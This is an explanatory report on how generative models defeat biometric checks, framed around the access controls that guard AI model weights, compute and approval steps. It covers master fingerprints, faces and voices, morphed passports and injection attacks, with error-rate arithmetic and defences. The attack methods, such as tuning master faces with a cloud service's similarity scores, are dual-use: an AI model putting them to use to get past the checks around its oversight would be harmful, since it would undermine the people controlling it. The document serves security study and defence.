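# Generative AI against biometric authentication, and the access controls that protect AI oversight

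## How a biometric check decides and where a forgery enters

Biometric authentication automatically recognises people by bodily or behavioural traits such as fingerprints, faces and voices. Some of the checks around powerful AI models rely on it, or on a colleague recognising a face on a screen or a voice on the phone. Generative AI models, which produce new images, sound and video, can now imitate people well enough to pass some of those checks.

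Oversight infrastructure is the set of systems people use to control AI models. It includes the stored model weights, the computers that run the models, and the steps at which a person must approve an action. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Whoever controls the computers decides who can run a model and at what scale. An approval step is only as reliable as the check on the approver's identity.

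### From enrolment to decision

A biometric check starts with enrolment. A sensor captures a sample, such as an image of a finger, and software extracts its distinguishing features and stores them as a template, a numerical summary of the trait. For fingerprints, the features are often minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) describe each minutia by three numbers, two for its position and one for the direction of the ridge.

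When the person returns, the sensor takes a new sample, the software reduces it to the same kind of summary, and a matcher scores how alike the two summaries are. They are almost never identical, because a finger lands at a different angle or the light changes. So the operator sets a threshold, the similarity score above which the system declares a match. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi, 2023) uses a simple version in which each template is a string of zeros and ones. The matcher counts the positions at which two strings differ and accepts if the count is within a fixed tolerance.

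The threshold determines two error rates. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own template that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logging in to government systems, notes that operators usually favour a low FMR because a rejected user can try again. Good algorithms reject few genuine users even at a strict threshold. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that even a face algorithm ranked 112th in one category of NIST's continuing test rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs with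 the FMR set to one in a million.

Unlocking a phone is an example of verification, in which the system compares the new sample with the template of the one person the user claims to be. In identification, which NIST illustrates with access to an office, the user claims no identity and the system searches every stored template for a match. Each extra template adds another chance of error. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* puts the chance that a stranger matches at least one of N enrolled people at 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. This is roughly N × FMR while that product is small. For an office of 1,000 staff and an FMR of 0.01%, the chance is about 9.5%. A significant minority of search algorithms do not follow the formula, some because they adjust their scores to keep the error rate constant as the database grows.

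Coworkers enrolled in the same system can also match each other. Durbet and colleagues calculated that in a vein-recognition system with 100 users, and therefore 4,950 pairs, an FMR of 0.01% gives a 39% chance that at least one pair could pass for each other.

### How often a stranger gets in

A zero-effort impostor is someone who presents their own unaltered finger, face or voice and hopes to be accepted as another person. To get in, this impostor needs only one wrong match among all the comparisons the system makes. Suppose the user has m stored templates, any one of which will do, and the impostor has t tries. A single comparison correctly fails with probability 1 − FMR, and all m × t of them fail with probability (1 − FMR)^(m × t), if they are independent. The chance of getting in is what remains:

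1 − (1 − FMR)^(m × t)

The number of templates matters most on phones. A small fingerprint sensor captures only part of the fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints to cover the different ways a finger may touch the sensor. Bontrager and colleagues modelled each finger as 12 partial prints and counted a match with any of them as a success.

| FMR per comparison | Stored templates (m) | Tries (t) | Chance of getting in |
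|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 1 | 11.4% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 5 | 5.8% |
| 0.01% | 12 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 0.002% | 5 | 5 | 0.05% |

The latest revision of NIST's guidelines tightened the requirement from 0.1% to 0.01%, which Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes partly to better technology. The guidelines allow at most 100 consecutive failures, and that many only with liveness detection, which is software or hardware that tries to tell a live person at the sensor from a fake.

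The last row of the table corresponds to a phone with five enrolled fingers. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* puts the chance that a random person could unlock a device at less than 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled fingerprint and up to 1 in 10,000 with five, which matches the formula. It puts the chance for a face at less than 1 in a million. After five failed tries, the device requires the passcode. If Apple's figures apply to a single try, a stranger who uses all five has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of unlocking the five-finger phone.

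These numbers are approximate because real comparisons are not independent. Twelve partial prints of one finger overlap, and an impostor who fails on the first try uses the same finger on the second. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) uses a formula of the same form for collisions between enrolled people and identifies independence as an important assumption. Error rates also vary between people. Doddington's zoo, a classification described in *How Unique Is a Face* (2021), divides users into sheep, who are easy to recognise; goats, who are hard to recognise; lambs, who are easy to imitate; and wolves, who easily pass for others. Apple warns that false matches are more likely between siblings who look alike and among children under 13.

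Differences between impostors make the formula overestimate the average stranger's chance of getting in and greatly underestimate a wolf's. If one person in 1,000 matched every template and everybody else matched none, the FMR would be 0.1%, and the formula would give a random stranger a 5.8% chance after five tries at a phone with 12 prints. The true chance would still be 0.1%, because the wolf would get in on the first try and the others never would.

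Wolves also distort the measurement of the FMR. Testers usually compare everyone in a test group with everyone else and choose a threshold from the resulting scores, but each person appears in many pairs, so the scores are not independent. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, applied this method to images of products, birds, cars and landmarks, and found false accepts at up to 2.87 times the intended rate. Khazem did not test faces, though the method is the same. A proof in the same paper covers the worst case, in which a rare identity resembles almost everyone. A threshold chosen in advance from a test group of 1,000 people can reliably guarantee a rate of only about 1 in 500, even though the group's 499,500 pairs seem ample evidence for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

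The FMR covers only zero-effort impostors. A deliberate attacker can look for a wolf, or use a generative model to make one, which is the idea behind master samples. The attacker can also copy the trait of one chosen victim, and then the FMR has no bearing on the outcome because it measures only the resemblance between strangers. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, attaches this warning to the error rate it requires in its test rules, *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

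FIDO's laboratories test fakes separately from zero-effort impostors, one type of fake at a time. A login device may accept at most 7% of attempts with each type for the higher certification level, and 15% for the lower. The required error rate against zero-effort impostors is 0.01%, so a device can pass at the higher level even if a fake succeeds 700 times as often as a stranger's own finger. The FIDO Alliance expects makers to aim well below the limits to avoid failing by chance, and actual products may do much better. Even so, a "1 in 10,000" claim on a data sheet doesn't predict how often a forgery will succeed.

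### Where a forgery enters

A forgery can enter through the enrolment photograph, before the first check. In a remote identity check, where people prove who they are from home, the reference is the picture on an identity document and the new sample is a selfie. If the document picture is false, or is a morph (a blend of two people's faces that matches both), the matcher can work perfectly and still admit the wrong person, then and at every later check.

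The next opening is the sensor. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the real sensor a fake, such as a printed face, a moulded finger or a video on a screen. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (2021) separates these from attacks on the inner modules because they require no access to the system and no knowledge of how it works, so anyone who can stand in front of the camera can try one. The same chapter reports that most leading face recognition systems, if they lack liveness detection, are fooled by simple tricks that an ordinary person would spot.

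An injection attack bypasses the sensor by feeding an image or video into the data stream, where the software receives it as though the camera had captured it. The image has no paper edge or screen glare to detect, because nobody held anything up to a lens. One defence is to authenticate the camera, so that the server accepts data only from a known device. Another is a challenge that the attacker cannot prepare for, such as random colours of light on the face or a phrase announced at the last moment. The FIDO Alliance reasons that responses to such challenges are difficult to generate on the fly, so this defence weakens as generation gets faster.

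Testing for injection lags behind testing for presentation attacks. The FIDO Alliance's 2025 rules had laboratories try presentation attacks on the product, but for injection they only checked the maker's documentation of its protections. NIST added controls against injection and forged media to its guidelines in July 2025. A year later, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against those guidelines, added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

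An attacker with access to the template database may not need to forge a biometric. *A Survey on Modality Characteristics, Performance Evaluation Metrics, and Security* (2019) describes an attack in which the intruder replaces a legitimate template with that of any other person, even someone outside the organisation. If the new template is the intruder's own, the intruder's real face matches it and passes liveness detection. An attacker who can only read the database may still steal templates and reconstruct the original traits from them, which *Biometrics* (2021) counts among the most serious threats.

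The last place a forgery can enter is through the person who can override the machine. Every system that wrongly rejects some legitimate users needs a fallback for them. NIST's guidelines recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. At 5%, a site with 1,000 staff who each take one check a day would see about 50 false rejections daily, and a guard or helpdesk worker who handles 50 honest colleagues a day will tend to expect the next one to be honest. An attacker may then do better to fail the biometric check on purpose and try to deceive that worker, whose error rate nobody has measured and who judges by the same face and voice that a generative model can imitate.

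### What a body proves, and to which machine

People can prove who they are with something they know, such as a password, something they hold, such as a key or a phone, or part of the body. Checking a password or cryptographic key gives a definite yes or no, whereas a biometric match is always probabilistic. More importantly, Temoshok and colleagues point out that biometric traits are not secrets. A camera captures a face, and a fingerprint stays behind on a glass. An engineer who has given one recorded talk has made both their face and voice public. Someone whose fingerprint is copied also can't easily replace it, as they could a stolen password. Techniques exist for scrambling biometric templates so that an operator can revoke and replace them, but few are available. For these reasons, NIST accepts a biometric only alongside a physical device.

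The computer that does the matching also matters. On many phones and laptops, the template never leaves the device. A successful match unlocks the device, or a secret key inside it, and the remote service receives proof that the key was present but no biometric data. An attacker with a forged finger must get hold of that particular phone, and then has five tries.

With central matching, the service collects samples over the network and compares them with templates on its own server. The attacker can then be anywhere, and each additional user gives them another template to match. A limit of five tries per account does little against somebody who makes one try at each of 1,000 accounts. At an FMR of 0.01%, the formula gives that attacker a 9.5% chance of opening at least one. Durbet and colleagues calculate that if the server searches all 1,000 templates at every attempt, the median attacker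 gets in after about seven samples. Temoshok and colleagues recommend local matching because central servers allow attacks on a larger scale.

Even with local matching, Apple devices accept the passcode at any time in place of a fingerprint or face, so a thief who has watched the owner type it does not need a forgery.

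## Master prints and master faces that match many people

An attacker who has neither the passcode nor a copy of the owner's finger can still try a master sample, which is a fingerprint, face or voice that matches many people's templates. The sample can come from a generative model or from a "wolf", a real person whose biometrics naturally match many others. The attacker needs no information about the account's owner.

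### Why one sample can match many people

A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Two photographs match if their points lie closer together than a set threshold. Developers train the software to put pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart, but this works only approximately. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, argue that some regions of the space end up crowded, and that a face in the middle of a crowded region falsely matches its neighbours. In the systems they examined, the faces of people aged 30 to 60 were spread more evenly than those of other age groups. One system was poor at telling young males apart, and the master faces made with it looked like boys. Nguyen and colleagues partly blame training photographs that were unbalanced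 by age and gender.

Phone fingerprint readers add a further weakness because they store small patches, each less distinctive than a whole print. Bontrager and colleagues note that with n enrolled fingers and k patches per finger, each touch has n × k chances to match, so five fingers with 12 patches each give 60 chances.

To make a master sample, researchers use a generative model to propose images and a search to keep and vary the ones that match the most people in a collection. Bontrager and colleagues found that even before the search, their randomly generated fingerprints produced false matches twice as often as real ones, which suggests that the model reproduced common ridge patterns more often than rare ones.

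### Master prints

Roy, Memon and Ross introduced the idea for fingerprints in 2017, under the name MasterPrint. *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* (2019) defines a MasterPrint as a partial print that matches more than 4% of the users in a database. Roy and colleagues found some among real fingerprints and constructed others, but only as lists of minutiae, and making a fake finger requires an image. Bontrager and colleagues generated complete images, which they called DeepMasterPrints.

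Their data came from 720 people, with 12 partial prints each. They searched for master prints on half of the people, making a separate print for each threshold, and tested the results on the other 360. At an FMR of 1%, a single print matched 76.67% of the test group. The print for 0.1% matched 22.50%, and the print for 0.01% matched 1.11%, which is four people. By the formula for repeated tries, an ordinary stranger's finger would match about 11%, 1.2% and 0.1% of people with 12 stored prints, so the master prints did roughly 7, 19 and 9 times better. The last figure is uncertain because it rests on only four matches. The 0.01% print had matched 25 people in the half used for the search, so most of its success did not carry over to new people.

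The prints also worked unevenly on two matchers, one older and one newer, that Bontrager and colleagues had not used in the search. At an FMR of 0.1%, a print modelled on phone-sensor images matched 2.78% of people on the older matcher and 3.61% on the newer. A print modelled on inked fingerprints matched 23.06% on the older matcher and only 0.83% on the newer. Bontrager and colleagues describe their prints as roughly 10 to 30 times more effective than a random one on these systems, but that comparison appears to leave out the 12 stored prints for each person. With those included, a stranger's print would match 1.2% of people, so 2.78% and 3.61% are gains of two to three times.

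Since most devices allow several tries, Charity, Memon and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints*, generated sets of up to ten prints that complement each other. One method looks for prints that match people missed by those already in the set, and the other for prints whose matches differ as much as possible from theirs. They used the same fingerprint collection but a newer version of the matcher, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

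| Share of people matched | Tries | FMR 1% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary print, by the formula | 1 | 11.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Earlier single MasterPrint | 1 | 33.4% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| Earlier set of five MasterPrints | 5 | 77.9% | 30.7% | 6.9% |
| DeepMasterPrint (Bontrager and colleagues) | 1 | 76.7% | 22.5% | 1.1% |
| Sets of up to ten prints (Charity and colleagues) | 10 | 94–97% | 33–41% | 2.4–2.5% |

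Ten randomly generated prints matched 54% of people at an FMR of 1% and 7% at 0.1%, so a good part of the success in the first column comes from the lax threshold alone. The last column applies to systems that meet NIST's current requirement of 0.01%. At that threshold, the attacks succeeded against between 1% and 7% of people, and the newer, larger sets did no better than the old set of five.

An attacker who learns something about the victim can achieve higher match rates at that setting. *PrintListener* (2024) describes an attack that infers features of a person's fingerprint from the sound of their finger swiping across a screen, then generates prints based on those features. Within five tries at the 0.01% setting, the attack matched up to 26.5% of partial prints and 9.3% of complete ones. The generated prints aren't pure master prints, because the attack depends on a recording of the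 victim.

### Master faces

*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) reported that nine generated faces matched between 44% and 64% of 5,749 people on three face recognition systems. Nine strangers would together match about 0.9% at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. These results suggest that faces do not resist this kind of attack better than partial fingerprints, even though a camera sees the whole face and the system does not have to store a dozen fragments of it.

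Those percentages overstate the attack's success, because the search and the test used the same 5,749 people. In a fairer test, Shmelkin and colleagues searched on 4,038 people and tested on the remaining 1,711, and a single face still matched between 17% and 22% of them. The highest figures, 64% and 22%, come from a system set to its recommended threshold, while the other two systems were set to an FMR of about 0.1%.

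In a side experiment on one system, they found nine points in the matcher's numerical space that together matched 91.6% of the people. When they tried to turn those points back into pictures, software detected a face in only two of the nine, and the best picture matched about 2% of people. So the matcher was even weaker than the master faces suggested, and the hard part was producing a picture that the matcher would map to one of those points.

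Nguyen and colleagues found that success depended heavily on knowing the target. They counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more people than an ordinary stranger did. When the attacker's system shared the target's design and training data, and the search used photographs from the same collection as the enrolled people, 9 of 12 attacks worked. When all of these differed, 1 of 48 worked.

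They also showed that a master face can still work after being printed or displayed on a screen and then photographed. They photographed two master faces on plain paper, photo paper and a laptop screen, using a phone and a better camera, and 19 of 24 such attacks exceeded the ordinary false match rate. But that rate was already about 10%, too high for any serious access control, and the systems had no liveness detection. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often a master face would open a real door.

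#### The case that master faces do not work

The most thorough challenge came from Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*. They tested the master faces published by Shmelkin's and Nguyen's groups against six newer face recognition systems, using three collections of 13,000 to 26,000 images each. At an FMR of 0.1% or stricter, a master face matched at most 0.31% of the people on average, and usually far fewer. A person counted as matched if any one of their photographs matched, a rule that favors the attacker. The similarity scores of the master faces were much like those of ordinary strangers.

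The published faces did no better on the photo collection that had supplied most of the material for the search. Terhörst and colleagues concluded that the earlier successes came from tuning the faces to particular recognition systems, and that knowing the population hardly helped.

They also offer a geometric argument about future systems. Suppose a system never matches two different people. Each person is a point on a sphere, and two points match if the distance between them is at most r. The capacity of the system is the largest number of points that fit on the sphere with every two more than r apart. A master face matches all the points within r of it, but those points must also be more than r apart from each other, so only a few can fit around it. Dividing the largest number that can fit there by the capacity gives the largest share of people that one master face could match.

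With r = 0.4 on a circle, two people fit around the master face, one on each side, and the share is 12.5%. On an ordinary sphere it falls to 7.5%. Face recognition systems commonly use 128 or 512 dimensions. According to Terhörst and colleagues, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number of people who fit around the master face grows only with the cube of that number, so the share soon becomes negligible. They estimate that an effective master face is possible only below about ten dimensions.

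The argument's weak point is its assumption of perfect separation. A system that satisfied it would have an FMR of zero and no crowded regions for a master face to exploit. The argument shows that master faces become less effective as recognition approaches perfection, but not how close any system in use has come. Terhörst and colleagues also extrapolated their numbers from solutions for 3 to 10 dimensions, and they recommend using the results only for a sense of scale. Their experiment tested old master faces on new systems. Nobody had yet made master faces for the new systems, and the researchers allowed that a system might be vulnerable to faces made specifically for it.

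#### Faces tuned to a commercial service

Paik, Kim and colleagues exploited that opening in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026). Many organisations rent face recognition from a cloud provider, which often names its customers in its publicity. The attacker needs an account with the same provider, about $100 for comparisons, and a public collection of face photographs. The service returns scores for pairs of those photographs, and those scores reveal enough about the crowded regions of the matcher's space to make faces that fall in them. Paik and colleagues start from the best points in that space and then produce pictures for them, the step at which Shmelkin and colleagues had failed.

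They report success rates up to 9.5 times those of ordinary strangers within at most 30 tries. The 9.5-fold gain came with five tries, not 30, at an FMR of 0.001% on one open-source system, where the faces matched 0.076% of the targets. That is at most ten photographs, since the whole collection holds 13,233. On a second collection, the gain in the same setting was only fourfold. At an FMR of 0.01%, the largest gain on the same system was 8.17-fold, also with five tries, for a success rate of 0.44%. On another open-source system, the gain reached 8.27-fold with ten tries, for a success rate of 0.79%.

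The table gives the highest success rate that Paik and colleagues measured in each setting, across two collections of target faces. The column for strangers is the FMR multiplied by the number of tries.

| FMR | Tries | Strangers | Master faces, open-source systems | Master faces, commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3% | 12.5% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.05% | 0.45% | 0.16% |
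| 0.01% | 30 | 0.3% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 0.005% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 0.001% | 30 | 0.03% | 0.31% | 0.15% |

These are poor odds for an attacker who wants one particular person's account. Even with complete knowledge of the recognition system, 30 tries at an FMR of 0.01% succeeded against only 3.0% of people. The odds are better if any account will do, as with a camera at an office door that searches everyone enrolled. For such systems, Paik and colleagues use the same formula as NIST. With their 0.16% success rate for five tries on the commercial service, an attacker would get into an office with 1,000 staff about 79% of the time, compared with 39% for five random strangers. A door that admits random strangers that often needs a stricter threshold anyway, but a master face makes the need more urgent, particularly if the door leads to the computers that hold model weights.

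Tuning the faces to the service explains only part of the gain. When Paik and colleagues made the faces on their own system without using the commercial service, 30 tries at an FMR of 0.01% succeeded up to 0.57% of the time, compared with 0.33% for the strangers they measured and 1.04% for the tuned faces. This complicates the finding of Terhörst and colleagues that master faces don't transfer to new systems, because faces made by a better method than the older ones transfer a little.

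The results are also limited to comparisons between digital images. Paik and colleagues did not hold a printed face up to a camera, test against liveness detection, or attack a working deployment. An attacker would first have to get past defences such as liveness detection, so the rates in the table are best read as the chance that the matcher fails once the other defences have failed.

The faces mostly look like white men, but they matched women and people of other ethnic groups. Paik and colleagues attribute their appearance to the method that turned points into pictures, which drew on web photographs, where white and male faces are over-represented. A guard who glanced at the enrolled photograph would probably catch some of these false matches.

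### Master voices

Systems that recognise people by voice have crowded regions too. In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) altered recordings to resemble as many speakers as possible. A "dictionary attack" normally tries a list of common passwords, but here the list consists of voices. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the altered recordings matched on average 69% of the women and 38% of the men in a population the attacker had no data on. Marras and colleagues could not explain the difference between the sexes. Their strictest setting was 1%, a hundred times looser than NIST's requirement, so these results should be compared with the first column of the fingerprint table.

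The alterations were a faint hiss that exploited quirks of one system. A recording that matched 90% of women on the system it was made for matched no more than 6% on any of three others, barely better than the untouched original. Marras and colleagues then used a voice-cloning program and let the search change the voice itself. A voice made this way matched only 27% of women on its target system, but it matched 11% to 17% on the other three, where the starting voice had matched 4% to 10%. This suggests that some kinds of voice pass easily for others on many systems, as natural wolves do. Marras and colleagues simulated playback through a loudspeaker and a microphone but did not test it in a real room.

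### Defences

The most effective defence is a stricter threshold. With 30 tries on the open-source systems, master faces succeeded at most 0.31% of the time at an FMR of 0.001%, almost exactly the rate for ordinary strangers at 0.01%. Making the threshold ten times stricter therefore cancels the attack's advantage, but it can also reject more genuine users. The commercial service wrongly rejected about 0.3% of genuine pairs at either setting on a standard set of face photographs, but rejections rose from 4.4% to 6.3% on a harder set that tests recognition across age.

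Limiting the number of tries helps almost as much. Reducing the tries from 30 to five lowered the best attack result on the commercial service from 1.0% to 0.16%. But a limit protects only if the device enforces it, and *BrutePrint* (2023) describes an attack that got around the limits on smartphone fingerprint readers. A limit as high as the 100 failures that NIST's rules allow also gives an attacker more tries than any of the experiments above used.

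A larger fingerprint sensor makes master prints less effective, because a bigger patch is more distinctive and the phone needs fewer of them. The figures in *PrintListener*, 26.5% for partial prints and 9.3% for complete ones, suggest the size of the benefit, although even 9.3% is high. Where the sensor has to stay small, the phone's templates can be selected to resist MasterPrints, using a 2019 method by Roy, Memon and Ross that is cited in *Biometric Masterkeys* (2021). *A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation* proposes changing the matcher instead. Storing fewer patches also helps. At an FMR of 0.01%, going from 12 to six halves a stranger's chance of a match, but the phone rejects its owner more often.

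Makers of face recognition can try to remove the crowded regions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend balanced training data and training methods that spread people out more evenly by age, gender and race as well as identity. In their tests, a system trained on a much larger collection was vulnerable to fewer master faces than one with the same design and less data, but it was still vulnerable to some. They also suggest liveness detection and software that detects generated images, but warn that in 2021 neither worked reliably on unfamiliar kinds of fake.

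An operator who rents face recognition can make the tuning harder. A login page should answer only yes or no, because an attacker can use a similarity score to see how close each attempt came. If the operator does not name its supplier, the attacker has no reason to choose one service over another, but privacy rules often require organisations to disclose how they handle face data, and sometimes who handles it. Secrecy would also be an incomplete defence, as the untuned faces show. The supplier could also add random noise to the scores it returns. Paik and colleagues propose this but have not tested it, and they believe that reading the commercial service's scores inaccurately already reduced their success there.

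All of these measures make a successful attack less likely. Requiring a physical device as well, such as a security key or phone, also limits whom an attacker can target. Someone who has stolen one device can attack only its owner, and a few tries against a single account are unlikely to succeed.

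## Morphed photographs that match two people

A badge or a key limits an attacker only if its issuer gave it to the right person. Issuers usually check this by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph on a passport or identity card. If that photograph is a morph, two different people can pass the check.

### One genuine passport, two travellers

According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni gave the first academic description of the attack in their 2014 paper *The Magic Passport*. Ngan and Grother's report is NIST's guidance for organisations that have to detect and investigate morphs.

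*Face morphing attacks* (Kramer, Mireku and colleagues, 2019) describes how the scheme begins. Person A has no criminal record, and person B has one that prevents international travel. A applies for a passport with a photograph that blends both faces. The image still looks like A, so the passport office accepts it and prints it on a genuine passport. B can then travel under A's name, because a border guard or an automated gate will probably also accept the photograph as B. Ngan and Grother call the result a "fraudulently obtained genuine" document. Because the passport office made it, an inspector who checks the booklet or its chip for signs of forgery finds none.

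The scheme works best when A and B are the same sex and similar in age and race, because a blend of two very different faces resembles each only weakly, and an alert official would notice. Making a morph takes little expertise, since phone apps, desktop programs and generative models can all do it.

Criminals have sold morphed passports to travellers. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* describes a 2020 case, presented by Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry, in which authorities caught several passengers from one flight with morphed passports. The passengers had passed through automated gates before a Polish border guard spotted one of them. They wanted to claim refugee status in Canada and had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros each. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Busch, 2022) reports that police at Ljubljana airport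 found more than 40 cases in 12 months of Albanian citizens travelling on Slovenian passports. According to Torkar's answers at a NIST conference (NIST, 2022), a crime group searched for Slovenian citizens who resembled its customers. Investigators matched the fingerprints stored in the passport chips to the Slovenians who had applied for the passports, which helped to prosecute the applicants. A fingerprint check at the border would therefore have exposed the travellers.

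Nobody knows how common morphs are, because agencies can count only the ones they notice, and an agency without a detector will notice few. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports that European border inspectors have found over 1,000. iMARS, an EU-funded research project on morphing that ran from 2020 to 2024, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never found a morph, and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. At a later NIST conference, ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 incidents in 2024 alone, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*.

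People may already be using generative models to make morphed photographs. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes suspect photographs that Australia's immigration department received through its visa app. In each, the inner part of the traveller's face appeared to be set into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Officials suspected that a generative tool had been used but had no original photographs to confirm it.

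### Why better face recognition has not removed the threat

Suppose faces are points in space and two photographs match when their points are at most r apart. If the points for A and B are 1.5r apart, neither person passes for the other, but a photograph whose point falls halfway between them is 0.75r from each and matches both. In this simplification, a morph can work for any two people whose points are less than 2r apart. Real morphs don't land exactly halfway, and each new photograph of A lands in a slightly different place, so some morphs fail.

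Reducing r would stop more morphs but also reject more honest travellers. A passport photograph may be ten years old, and the light at an airport gate differs from the light in a photo studio. Matteo Ferrara, one of the attack's discoverers, told the 2022 conference that gates must tolerate both while keeping the FMR at 0.1%. Ngan and Grother note that a morph's score tends to fall between those typical of the same person and those typical of different people. Ageing, injury, plastic surgery and poor image quality push genuine comparisons into the same range, so no single threshold separates morphs from old photographs.

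NIST's continuing *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures the share of morphs that match both contributors when each matcher's threshold is set to an FMR of 0.01%. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, results Mei Ngan presented in May 2026 showed that five leading developers' matchers had become much better at recognising the same person over seven years, but little or no less vulnerable to morphs. In 2022 she had reported that the more accurate matchers tended to be especially vulnerable. A likely reason is that developers improve accuracy by training matchers to recognise a person in an imperfect photograph, and a morph resembles an imperfect photograph of each contributor.

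Ngan hopes that morphs will stop being a problem if developers build matchers that can tell twins apart. Such matchers would have to rely on details that differ even between nearly identical faces, and a morph probably cannot preserve those details for both people. Until then, an operator needs a separate program to look for morphs.

### Detection from one photograph or two

A morph detector has two error rates. The morph miss rate is the share of morphs it accepts as genuine, and the false detection rate is the share of genuine photographs it flags as morphs. Setting the detector to catch more morphs also makes it flag more genuine photographs, a trade-off similar to the one in setting a matcher's threshold.

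Some detectors examine only the suspect photograph, as a passport office must when a new applicant sends one in. They look for traces of the blending, such as inconsistent skin texture or unnatural edges around the irises and nostrils. Other detectors compare the suspect photograph with one known to be genuine, such as one taken at a border gate. These usually use face recognition to look for a mismatch in identity between the two images, so they depend less on how the forger made the blend.

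The first kind has improved greatly since *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found miss rates above 88% at a false detection rate of 1%. The one exception was a program from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of a set of morphs made by methods from the same university. Its miss rate rose by 49% when Ngan and colleagues printed those morphs and scanned them back in, as happens to photographs in postal applications.

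Single-photograph detectors remain weak against morphs made with unfamiliar software. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best of them caught up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false detection rate when trained on examples from the same morphing software, but that the rate could fall well below 40% on morphs from other software. The best detectors that also had a second, genuine photograph caught between 72% and 90% across all the kinds of morph tested. Because an attacker can choose the software, the steadier two-photograph result is more useful.

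In May 2026 Ngan said that one of the leading two-photograph detectors would catch about 72% of morphs while flagging one genuine photograph in 100, which agrees with the lower end of that range. She considered the best systems very close to being useful in operation and suggested running them behind the scenes first, with staff investigating flagged cases afterwards. Biometric Update reported in October 2025 that the best programs were approaching error rates of 2% for both missed morphs and flagged genuine photographs, the level experts consider workable, but that was for low-quality morphs.

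NIST also adds new kinds of morph to the test as they appear, most recently two made with diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. How hard these are to detect depends on the detector. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology told a workshop in May 2026 that diffusion morphs are the most difficult to detect because they lack the flaws of older methods, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. *FD-MAD* (2026), however, reports equal error rates (EERs) of 8.5% and 5.3% for two existing single-photograph detectors on a set of diffusion morphs, but up to 20.6% and 18.0% on morphs made in other ways. The EER is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses morphs as often as it flags genuine photographs. A detector may recognise diffusion morphs easily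 if it has learned the traces that diffusion leaves, and may miss almost all of them if it has not.

Researchers are trying to make detectors less dependent on known software. Marija Ivanovska's team at the University of Ljubljana trained a detector on artificial traces like those blending leaves, without making any morphs, and found that it coped better with high-quality morphs. Another approach, called demorphing, uses the live photograph to reconstruct the accomplice's face from the document. A good reconstruction would give investigators a face to search for, which an ordinary detector's score does not. NIST has added a separate test for demorphing.

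### How many flags are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, 100 of them with morphed photographs, and runs the detector that Ngan described.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphs | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Genuine photographs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All applications | 10,071 | 989,929 | 1,000,000 |

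Only 72 of the 10,071 flags are for actual morphs, or about one in 140. If morphs were ten times as common, about one flag in 15 would be correct. A flag therefore justifies a second look but not an accusation of fraud. At ten minutes each, the second looks would take roughly 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. A national passport office could afford that, but the reviewer would need to be able to tell a morph from a genuine photograph.

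Adding a second automated check and flagging only photographs that fail both would reduce the workload but catch fewer morphs. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, 100 genuine photographs and 52 morphs would fail both, so about a third of the flagged photographs would be morphs. The other 48 morphs would get through. In practice the mistakes would not be independent, because an old or badly lit photograph can cause errors in both programs.

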